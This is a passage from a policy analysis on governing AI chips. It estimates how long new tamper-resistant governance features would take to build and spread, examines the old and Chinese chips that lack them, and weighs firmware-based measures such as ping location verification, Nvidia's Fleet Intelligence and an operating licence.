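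Fabrication is the hardest step to speed up. A manufacturer can move urgent wafers to the front of the queue at each machine, but the layers still have to be built one at a time, and scarce capacity makes priority expensive. According to CNAS (2026), company leaders planning to expand their compute consistently name the capacity to manufacture AI chips as the bottleneck. A governance feature that takes up less than 1% of a chip uses almost none of that capacity once it is in production. However, test runs and delays do use capacity, and a chipmaker that can sell everything it makes will resist reopening a nearly finished design to add one.

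With all of these shortcuts, a plausible crash schedule might allow three months for specification, nine for design and verification, three for masks and fabrication, one for packaging and five for testing. That comes to 21 months, close to the lower end of the CNAS estimate, and gives a first shipment in October 2028. Nvidia would have to add the feature to Feynman, which would mean reopening a design in which it had already invested heavily.

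Overlapping steps makes mistakes more likely, because engineers build on decisions that others have not finished checking. One eight-month correction would push the first shipment back to June 2029, the same date as in the uncompressed fast case. Overlapping is therefore worth the risk if only speed matters, since a crash programme would need two serious corrections to finish later than an ordinary project with none. The main risk is to quality. A company under such pressure might ship a chip with a flaw that firmware could not repair, and a rival state might find the flaw after a treaty had come to depend on the chip.

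About nine of the 21 months come after tape-out, so a chipmaker that had a finished design in January 2027 could not ship the feature before about October 2027.

### The case that new silicon comes too late

Even if a chipmaker started a crash programme next month and it succeeded, the first chips with the new feature would appear in late 2028. Some of the best-informed forecasters expect AI to automate AI research before then. The new chips would be a small minority of AI chips at first, so treaty verification, which needs nearly complete coverage, would be the last use to become possible.

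The leading chip firms have not started this work. Funders gave flexHEG projects about $4 million in November 2024, and researchers demonstrated an early prototype the same month, but *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* found no active flexHEG projects at the time of its survey. CNAS based its estimate on the work of leading firms, whereas small companies and outside researchers have done most of the work on tamper protection so far. If the leading firms had begun when CNAS published its report, even its four-year estimate would have ended in January 2028. Each year without a decision delays the feature by another year, while companies keep filling data centres with chips that lack it.

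Petrie and Aarne, who want these features to succeed, provide some of the best evidence for this worry. They note that companies plan to build very large data centres between 2025 and 2030, and that AI development after 2030 may use the same hardware even if transformative AI comes several years later. They therefore set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027. But their estimate for features built into new chips, counted from its publication in April 2025, ends between late 2028 and early 2033. By that estimate, new chips could not have met their target, which is one reason they put so much effort into designs that others could add to existing chips.

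A governance feature that requires new chips could arrive too late if transformative AI comes soon. If transformative AI takes until the late 2030s, there is plenty of time to build the feature, but China may by then make competitive AI chips without it, which could make the feature too easy to avoid.

The writer who argued that new chip factories would come too late if AI advances quickly added that if it advances slowly, who uses AI will matter much more than who makes the chips. Factories do take a long time to build. TSMC announced its Arizona factory in 2020 and needed about five years to produce the first chips there. But critics pointed out that the argument lumped together policies that take effect at very different speeds. They said that restrictions on chip sales imposed in 2025 could affect Chinese AI models by 2027, while restrictions on chipmaking machines would take until about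 2030.

The writer accepted this, agreed that a simple split between short and long timelines had been misleading, and conceded that export controls on chips probably did matter. By the end of the exchange, the writer considered the whole question very unclear, but still held that under the fastest timelines it was too late for decisive action on chip production. The claim about production seems right.

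Adding a feature to new chips takes longer than banning sales, because it requires a new design, but much less time than moving production, because it requires no new factory. The critics also thought China was much less likely to catch up in chipmaking before 2035 than after, mainly because it lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which are extremely hard to develop. If they are right, new features could spread from about 2030 to 2035 while most advanced chips still come from companies that allied governments can regulate. The usefulness of that period depends partly on whether AI has already arrived by then, and forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive.

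The "too late" argument is therefore a persuasive reason not to rely on new silicon for a treaty that has to work before 2030. It is a much weaker reason not to begin, because the same delays mean that anyone who wants the feature by 2032 has to start now. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives about a 50% chance that tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, and only about 15% if governments take no significant initiative by then. On those numbers, the decision to start affects the date more than any manufacturing step does.

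The argument also assumes that the chips installed before the feature arrives will be enough to do whatever governments want to prevent, which design timelines alone can't establish. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing quickly, chips sold after 2029 could soon outnumber all those sold before. If growth slows, or if companies keep older chips running longer, chips without the feature will remain important well into the 2030s.

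## How quickly new chips replace the old ones

AI companies buy so much compute each year that the chips they already own soon make up a minority of their compute. If recent growth continued, a governance feature built into every new chip would cover half of the world's AI compute about nine months after those chips went on sale. The old chips would still work, though, and for some purposes the amount of compute without the feature matters more than its share of the total.

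### The arithmetic of coverage

Call the world's stock of AI compute S on the day the first chips with the feature ship. If sales of compute have long grown by a steady factor G every year, the stock grows by G too, so after t years it is S × G^t. Everything above the original S consists of chips sold since the feature appeared. If a share c of those new chips carries the feature, dividing the covered compute by the total gives:

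coverage = c(1 − G^(−t))

This ignores the scrapping of old chips, which would raise coverage a little.

Analysts count the stock in H100-equivalents, units of compute equal to one Nvidia H100, to add up chips of different speeds. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's earlier figure of 3.3 times a year since 2022 describes the total stock rather than new sales, and it includes the 2023 boom, when Epoch AI found that quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's newest chips, Rubin, show up in its sales.

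The table gives coverage if every new chip carries the feature (c = 1).

| Yearly growth in compute (G) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% |

The last row matters because the current pace may not last until a new feature ships. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output, and does not guarantee rapid growth after that. Even if growth stopped suddenly, coverage would be close to the figures in the last row. If companies bought the same amount every year as in the year before the feature arrived, coverage would be 38% after one year, 55% after two and 64% after three.

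Growth in chip sales is probably linked to AI timelines. Leading AI developers have been quadrupling their compute every year, and Epoch AI thinks that once they use most of the world's supply, they could keep that up only if AI started to speed up the whole economy. Someone who expects transformative AI soon should therefore expect faster replacement than someone who expects the boom to fade. But replacement cannot begin until the new chips exist. An agreement to slow AI down would also slow replacement. If it stopped companies from buying chips, the feature meant to verify the agreement would spread no further.

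### What slows the first two years

Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. A one-quarter delay would reduce coverage of working chips after a year from 60% to 50%, and a two-quarter delay would reduce it to 37%.

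Chipmakers also keep selling the previous generation for a while, which keeps c below 1 at first. For example, Nvidia began shipping its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, around October 2022. Based on Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, Hopper chips made up about 77% of the compute Nvidia sold from the start of 2022 to the end of 2023. Without further sales of the older A100 generation, the share would have been about 86%. Nvidia's total compute sold since the start of 2022 grew sevenfold in the roughly 15 months after Hopper began shipping, during the boom. At today's growth rate, the same changeover would have given Hopper a share of about 60%.

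The next changeover was uneven too. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, first sold in late 2024, had reached roughly 70% of sales by April 2025, but sales of the older Hopper chips rose again the following quarter. If only half the compute sold in a feature's first year had the feature, and all compute sold afterwards did, coverage would be 30% after one year and 72% after two, compared with 60% and 84% if all new compute had it from the start.

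These factors make little difference after three years, but they matter a good deal if the deadline falls soon after the first shipment. If an uncompressed project starts in January 2027 and goes well, its feature would ship in mid-2029 and probably cover less than half of working compute in mid-2030.

### Why published estimates are longer

The usual assumption is that deployment takes three to five years, which seems slow compared with a formula that gives 84% after two years. Most of the published figures measure other things.

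| Source | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | 3 to 5 years | Replacing the chips in major data centres |
| Ansari, following CNAS | 4 years | Reaching "sufficiently widespread" deployment |
| Petrie and Aarne | 2.7 to 3.9 years | New chips displacing older ones from frontier AI development |
| Epoch AI | 3.9 years (median) | From a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it |
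| Epoch AI | About 4 years | From a generation's introduction until it makes up less than half of Nvidia's total compute |

At current growth, the formula gives coverage of 94% after three years, 97% after four and 99% after five, so nearly complete coverage takes roughly three to five years. At G = 1.5, the same periods give 70%, 80% and 87%. An assumption of four years is therefore reasonable if the goal is to cover almost every chip, but too long if covering most of them is enough.

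The 3.9-year median comes from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), which gives a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years for individual designs. It is the most relevant figure for a rule about training frontier models because it shows when developers stop using a chip for that purpose. But it is longer than the time a new chip needs to take over frontier training, for two reasons. It is measured from the old chip's release, which may be two years before its successor arrives, and it runs until publication, which can come months after training.

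The figure of about four years for Nvidia's older generations includes the years when Nvidia was still selling them. At the 2.3-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured for Nvidia's chips, the chips that exist on any given day make up less than half of the total after ten months. The rest of the four years is mostly the time a generation is on sale. Only the ten months matter for a governance feature, because the chipmaker could put it in every chip sold from the start of that period.

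### Who owns the compute

A world average combines owners that differ widely. The five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), the companies with the largest fleets of data centres, held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Google alone held about a quarter. Compute is similarly concentrated by location. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

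This makes domestic rules easier. Five companies that buy chips every quarter could raise coverage of most of the world's compute, and their old chips sit in buildings that regulators know about. The American installed base is also likely to be covered sooner than average if American firms keep growing faster than everyone else.

The companies that train the most capable models may be quicker still. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, and at that rate chips bought after the feature appeared would make up 75% of its compute after one year and 94% after two. There are two reasons not to rely on this. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading companies will no longer be able to grow faster than everyone else, probably around the time a new feature would first ship. These companies can also add compute without buying new chips, by renting old ones. Anthropic,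 for example, recently agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI built in Memphis.

The five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller models and rented services for other businesses. A governance feature that covered only frontier companies would miss most of the compute that somebody could use to build something dangerous, though it would cover the companies most likely to build it first.

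### Whose new chips would carry the feature

The value of c depends mainly on how many chipmakers take part. Nvidia supplied over 66% of total AI compute at the end of 2025. If Nvidia alone adopted a feature and kept that share, coverage would be about 40% after one year and 62% after three, and could never exceed two-thirds. Nvidia's share may well fall. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, about a third of what Nvidia should ship in an average quarter this year. Google mostly uses these chips itself or rents them out, so a rule written for chips that companies sell could miss them entirely unless it also applied to chips that a company makes for its own use.

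While chips are scarce, buyers who dislike the feature will probably accept it rather than wait for another supplier. Most leading AI companies want more chips than they can get, and hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. If supply caught up with demand, buyers could be choosier, and a chipmaker could advertise that its chips lacked the feature.

### Why the old chips matter more than their share

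The strongest reason to distrust all these percentages is that the old stock does not shrink. Coverage of 94% after three years means that the new chips have about 15 times as much total compute as the old ones, but the old ones can still do everything they could before.

Old chips' share of total compute is a sensible measure if governments worry about who will have the most powerful AI, because an illicit project on old chips would face rivals with 15 times as much compute. If they worry about something that needs a fixed amount of compute, such as training a model that can help make a biological weapon, everyone else's compute offers protection only if it can be used to defend against that threat.

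Under the rule for treaties given earlier, the chips without the feature must number fewer than R, the number a forbidden training run needs. With c = 1, the uncovered compute stays at S every year, and the covered share rises only because the total grows. So if the uncovered stock is too large when the feature ships, new sales alone will never meet the treaty condition.

The starting stock is large. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, give a rough size for R. Training the model took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and an H100 can do at most about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. At a third of that speed, 100,000 H100s would finish in about three months. By the end of 2025, the world's working AI chips could have done 120 to 160 such runs at once. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year until mid-2029, about 490 million H100-equivalents will lack a feature that first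 ships then. Even if growth drops to 1.5 times a year from 2027, the number will be nearly 140 million.

Better algorithms make the problem worse each year, though the estimates Barnett cites for their yearly effect range widely, from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Epoch AI found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of that fall, since chips do about 30% more computation per dollar each year. The rest comes from a mix of better algorithms, smaller models and changes in what companies charge. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) adds that the steepest falls are in the cost of running trained models, and that training them remains expensive.

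A factor of 3 a year is a cautious choice for training. A factor of 60 a year cannot last, since after three years Grok 4's training run would fit on half a chip. But AI now helps with the research that finds these savings, so 3 may already be too low.

Suppose a country has 2 million H100-equivalents when the feature first ships. China had about that many at the end of 2025, given that Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be roughly a third of the Chinese total. Suppose also that every chip the country adds afterwards has the feature, its total stock grows 2.5-fold each year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year.

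| Years after first shipment | Coverage | Compute without the feature (H100-equivalents) | Needed to match a 100,000-chip run | Such runs possible at once on old chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2 million | 100,000 | 20 |
| 1 | 60% | 2 million | 33,000 | 60 |
| 2 | 84% | 2 million | 11,000 | 180 |
| 3 | 94% | 2 million | 3,700 | 540 |

Coverage improves every year, but over three years the country's ability to train the forbidden model in secret grows 27-fold. The run also becomes easier to hide because it needs less power. An H100 draws 700 watts, and a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips do, so the original run would need around 140 megawatts and the same run three years later would need about 5. It is hard to conceal a 140-megawatt site, but the later run would use no more power than many ordinary buildings do.

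The example is pessimistic in assuming that no chips are scrapped. Epoch AI says AI chips last several years, though it calls the exact figures controversial, and it thinks many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Chips drop out of frontier training after about four years mainly because the work new chips do per watt rises by about 40% a year, which makes old ones expensive to run by comparison. A government hiding a training run would probably pay the extra electricity bill. Even if 90% of the old chips were gone after three years, the remaining 200,000 could still do 54 of these runs at once.

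Old chips may become outdated faster for running AI agents than for training. Agents depend heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, and newer designs have improved both. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold. If these rates held for three years after new chips began to include a governance feature, older chips would make up about 6% of the world's compute and 1% of its capacity to run agents.

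Even 1% of a fast-growing total can be a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the chips installed at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens (pieces of text) a second from a model like Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. If one agent needs 100 tokens a second, a country with a tenth of those chips could run between half a million and 20 million agents. A superhuman AI researcher would probably be a larger model, so a country that stole its weights could run fewer copies, but it could start without buying any new chips.

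The old chips are the main reason that new chips cannot satisfy a strict treaty on their own. The old chips would have to be accounted for separately, through firmware updates, added equipment or inspections of the sites that house them.

### Chinese chips

China is the most likely source of new chips that lack the feature. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, and no more than 6% even at the edge of the uncertainty range. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reached a similar figure for 2026 even on very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's output, and expected 2% in 2027.

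High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, limits Huawei's chip output. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and with Chinese memory alone its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could make in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chinese chips have little effect on worldwide coverage so far. If every non-Chinese chipmaker adopted a feature, c would be about 97%, and coverage after three years would be 91% instead of 94%.

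The effect is much larger inside China. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the country's main source of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026. If half of China's new compute came from Huawei chips without the feature, coverage there could never pass 50%, even if every Nvidia chip had it. A treaty with China would need the feature in Huawei's chips too, which only the Chinese government could require.

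Huawei's small share is also a poor guide to what it could do with its chips. Its 2026 output would be enough for almost nine training runs the size of Grok 4's at once. Its output could also grow while its share falls. If Nvidia's output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 1% of it in 2028 would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei makes now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has just 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 has reached the 1.4 million H100-equivalents its owner planned, 7% is about 100,000, enough for one run the size of Grok 4's at a single site.

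Chinese production also limits how long a few allied governments can decide what goes into advanced chips. Ansari worries that this period will end at about the time engineers could have the features ready, but Epoch AI's evidence suggests that it will last until at least 2030. Huawei's chips should trail Nvidia's by three to four years until then, because China will probably not have its own advanced lithography machines this decade. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking layers of circuits, but it will not do so in its AI chips until 2030. Huawei also has few chips to spare for foreign customers while demand at home exceeds supply.

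Few forecasts extend past 2030, when most of the replacement would happen. If a project started in January 2027 and first shipped its feature between mid-2029 and mid-2031, worldwide coverage would pass 90% between about 2032 and 2034, assuming growth holds and every major chipmaker outside China takes part. Only a crash programme that shipped in October 2028 would get coverage of working chips to about 80% by the end of 2030.

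## What firmware and software can do on chips already sold

Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip, but many chips in use already have security hardware that a software update could use for new purposes. An update takes months to write rather than years, and it can reach the chips already sold, which make a strict treaty so hard to verify. Nvidia already offers software that helps customers show where their chips are. But the owner physically controls the chip and usually has to agree to the update.

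### What recent chips already contain

Nvidia's H100 already has the signed firmware and private key that governance features depend on. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) quotes a product brief that also lists rollback protection. The chip keeps a minimum version number that can only rise, and it rejects any firmware below that number, even if Nvidia signed it.

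Firmware updates can add governance features to chips already in use, which O'Gara and colleagues consider especially valuable. This requires rollback protection, because an owner could otherwise remove a feature by reinstalling older firmware that lacks it.

An update for the H100 and later chips could reach almost all of Nvidia's installed compute. On Epoch AI's figures, chips older than the H100 made up about 23% of the compute Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023. The total has since grown 2.3-fold a year, so their share was probably about 4% by the end of 2025. But Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Google, Amazon and Huawei would have to write updates for their own chips, and outsiders know less about those chips' security hardware.

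Some features need parts that the H100 lacks. The chip has circuits that encrypt data passing between it and the rest of the server, but O'Gara and colleagues think that protecting a job spread over several chips would probably require similar circuits on the fast links between them. An update could instead make chips challenge each other at random to prove their identity, but this would be less secure. Firmware can therefore help an H100 prove its identity, but trustworthy attestation of a training run on thousands of H100s is probably not possible.

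### From a delay to a distance

Location verification uses these parts most directly. A landmark server at a known location times the chip's signed reply to a random number. The number must be new each time, or an old reply would pass the check.

Each millisecond of delay means the chip can be at most 150 kilometres further away, since the signal has to go there and back. Suppose a company says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore gets its reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip is at most 1,200 kilometres from Singapore. The island of Hainan, in southern China, is about 1,950 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. It could still be in Sumatra or southern Thailand, but that may not matter to a US export official.

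Real signals take longer than the limit because light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip through even a perfectly straight fibre would take 3 milliseconds. These delays do no harm in this example, because any reply within 13 milliseconds rules out Hainan. They are a problem near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply came back in under a millisecond.

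Busy networks can only add delay, so the operator can ping a chip many times and keep the fastest reply. The choice of server also matters. In *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*, pings from the Fraser Valley in Canada came back several times faster from Amazon's cloud than from Microsoft's. Using the slower service would have produced a far larger circle of possible locations for the same computer.

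O'Gara and colleagues describe several ways to combine readings from multiple servers. One method uses past measurements to find the most likely position, and another still works if an attacker controls some of the servers. For sites near a sensitive border, they suggest adding satellite signals, though the owner would probably have to install an antenna.

### Time and cost

Researchers have built a rudimentary working prototype of the ping method for the H100, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Using the method widely would require adding or updating software on the chips. Regulators could then ask exporters or customers to run periodic checks.

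Cost estimates vary with the number of servers. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, was an early proposal for such a system. Ansari reports their estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that setup and maintenance would cost under $1 million over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest estimate is small compared with the value of the smuggling the system is meant to catch. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At that price, $12.5 million would buy about 330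 chips.

There is more disagreement about how long this would take. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that Nvidia could implement the feature in as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two to four years for tracking by pings. The estimates may differ because they assume different standards of security. That paper expresses doubt that the H100's rollback protection is secure enough and suggests that governments might need new chips. Ansari similarly considers the software version near-term but thinks a version with strong resistance to tampering still needs research.

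The main worry is the private key, since a landmark server locates whatever device holds it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip by physical characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but regulators would need it to work on hundreds of thousands of chips that age and run at different temperatures.

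### CSET's case for pings plus inspections

*Tracking AI Chips* (Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, CSET, September 2026) is the most thorough comparison of methods so far. It covers pings, other geolocation methods, inventory software, and inspections in person, by video and by mail, and judges each on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. According to CSET's *Export Controls* page, a companion cost-benefit analysis found pings more cost-effective and projected that their advantage would grow as companies install more chips. It recommended a ping system, with a few inspections to follow up its leads.

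The two methods make up for each other's weaknesses. A chip that stops responding might be broken, unplugged or being smuggled to China, and someone has to inspect the site to find out which. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces US export controls, has too few staff to visit every site. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, and the IAPS report mentions the possibility of AI-generated footage.

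CSET calls the cost of deploying location verification "feasible but non-trivial". Servers and firmware look cheap, so much of the cost probably comes from keeping records and following up leads. CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first, and have BIS decide after a trial period whether to mandate one. It also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after a resale, and a third party certified by BIS to run the servers.

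These recommendations point to two of the difficulties. Companies may not comply, and whoever runs the system may have a reason not to find anything. The paper stresses that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention and that reduce its net value. It expects location verification to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, which is a much more modest claim than that it would stop smuggling.

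IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and Transformer's account of smuggling suggests that much of it happens then. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some secure data centres have no internet connection, and that false alarms could disrupt honest customers. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press in May 2025, goes further and argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers, often in complicated arrangements that outsiders cannot see. Nvidia has since built a tracking service for over 100,000 chips, so that claim looks too strong. The article's argument that a location means little without context has held up better.

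### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described a location feature that Nvidia had shown only in private. The feature was an optional software update that estimated a chip's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia expected it to work first on its Blackwell chips and was exploring support for two older generations, Hopper (including the H100) and Ampere (including the A100).

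The feature became part of Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring data centres that Nvidia made generally available on 11 May (NVIDIA, 2026). Customers install a program on their servers that streams readings such as power use, temperature and hardware errors to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program's code is public so that customers can see what it collects. The service also lists a customer's chips and checks that their firmware is genuine. This check relies on Nvidia's confidential computing technology, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*.

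TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service supports Hopper, Blackwell and the newest generation, Vera Rubin, but provides cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An auditor checking a Hopper chip therefore has to rely more on a program running on the owner's server. The H100 prototype suggests that Nvidia could offer stronger verification for Hopper chips.

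At first customers could decline to take part, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought this made the software unlikely to do much against smuggling. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to join to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to the press release quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, they will have to use the tool to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits".

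Nvidia made the service generally available about five months after the December reports, and took nearly seven more months to make it compulsory for this group. The announcement came the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from Congress about how Nvidia's chips had reached China. The main obstacle seems to have been Nvidia's reluctance rather than engineering.

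The requirement is still vague. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how audits would verify locations, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalties. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. Even if each were worth three H100s, they would provide at most 2.5% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the total has grown since. Chips outside the United States and China are a better comparison for export controls, and they provide roughly 18% of the world's compute. If every enrolled chip were among them, the service would cover about a seventh of that group.

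Nvidia also runs the servers, which CSET advises against. Nvidia loses a customer whenever it finds one breaking the rules. Tom's Hardware reports that Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected chip diversion, by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the count may be right, but a government would want to check it. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, so Nvidia may not be able to check the count either.

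### Petrie's operating licence

A firmware operating licence would go further than Fleet Intelligence because it could stop a chip from computing. Nvidia or another chipmaker could send Petrie's minimal design to existing chips as a firmware update. The chip checks for an unused licence each time it starts and whenever its meter reaches zero, and it does not compute without one.

The meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. All AI chips can count them, and they closely track time in use, which is simple to regulate. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. He thinks the change is probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its graphics cards in 2021, because a licence does not have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

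The design reuses the H100's signature check, rollback protection and secure memory, but the memory could run out. Petrie suggests recording used licences in fuses that a chip can blow but never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses, and public documents do not show how many the H100 has. If each licence used one fuse and a chip had 100 left, the fuses would last under two years with weekly licences and about eight with monthly ones. But with monthly licences, a regulator who wanted to shut down a chip might have to wait a month. Switching off the chip would also erase its remaining allowance, so every restart would use another fuse. Petrie also suggests an alternative in which the chip requests fresh permission each time it starts. This needs no record of past licences but makes the system more complex.

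The regulator would approve licences and the chipmaker could distribute them. Data centres without internet connections could apply by email. A licence could also require signatures from several regulators, say two-thirds of an approved group, which might suit an agreement between states. Petrie proposes that researchers independent of the chipmakers attack the design before release, because a flaw in any version can still be exploited on every chip whose owner never installs the fix.

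Petrie thinks that, at best, chipmakers could deploy the licence within 12 months, then move to a more secure hardware version using the same licences and approval process. On that schedule, if work began in January 2027, the firmware would be ready by January 2028, about a year and a half before the first chips from an uncompressed silicon project. Halstead's August forecast, spread evenly over the period it covers, implies about a 75% chance that the automated coder will not have arrived by January 2028. Alexander's forecast gives about the same chance that AI will not yet be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's November forecast expects, even the licence would probably be too late.

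These dates rest on one researcher's rough estimate, made without access to Nvidia's private designs. He published it in April 2024, so a chipmaker that had acted on it immediately could have finished in 2025. Transformer reports that Nvidia instead assured customers its chips contain no kill switches and argued that putting them in GPUs would be a bad idea.

Some owners could defeat even a finished licence. Petrie accepts that without new hardware the design is open to physical attack, but thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Those obstacles may be enough to stop a smuggling ring. His later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes new silicon because firmware can have single points of failure that a sophisticated attacker could target.

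| Measure | Time | Chips it could reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location verification | 6 months to 4 years by published estimates | H100 and later, and possibly older chips | Gives an approximate region and cannot stop a chip |
| Fleet Intelligence | 5 months from first reports to general release | Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, with attestation only on the last two | Monitors chips whose owners install it |
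| Firmware operating licence | 12 months at best | H100 and any other chip with secure boot, rollback protection and secure memory | Weak against physical attack |

### Rented chips, smuggled chips and treaties

Software for location checks would show where a chip is, but not what models it trains or what data it processes. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund offers this as reassurance, but it is a serious limitation for AI safety. A chip in an approved data centre in Malaysia could be training a dangerous model, and its replies to pings would look the same as if it were running a film recommendation system.

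A chip's location also doesn't show who benefits from it. According to The Standard, some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of buying them. The chips never move, so they pass every location check. To deal with this, the United States has turned to separate rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. A licence tied to a chip would not catch these rentals either, unless the regulator also asked who the customers were.

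Owners can also refuse to install an update. Manufacturers could install the licensing firmware on new chips before selling them. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests either requiring the update by law or making warranties and easier approval of future purchases depend on it. These incentives should work on large cloud companies, which want both, but smugglers have no warranty to lose. Firmware written now will not affect chips already smuggled into China unless their owners choose to install it.

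Under a treaty, China would also have to trust the firmware. Its cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could be back doors, which the company denies. Beijing might reasonably refuse to let an American company's firmware control whether Chinese data centres can run. It would have more reason to accept the firmware if its own engineers had inspected the code and each licence needed a Chinese signature as well as an American one.

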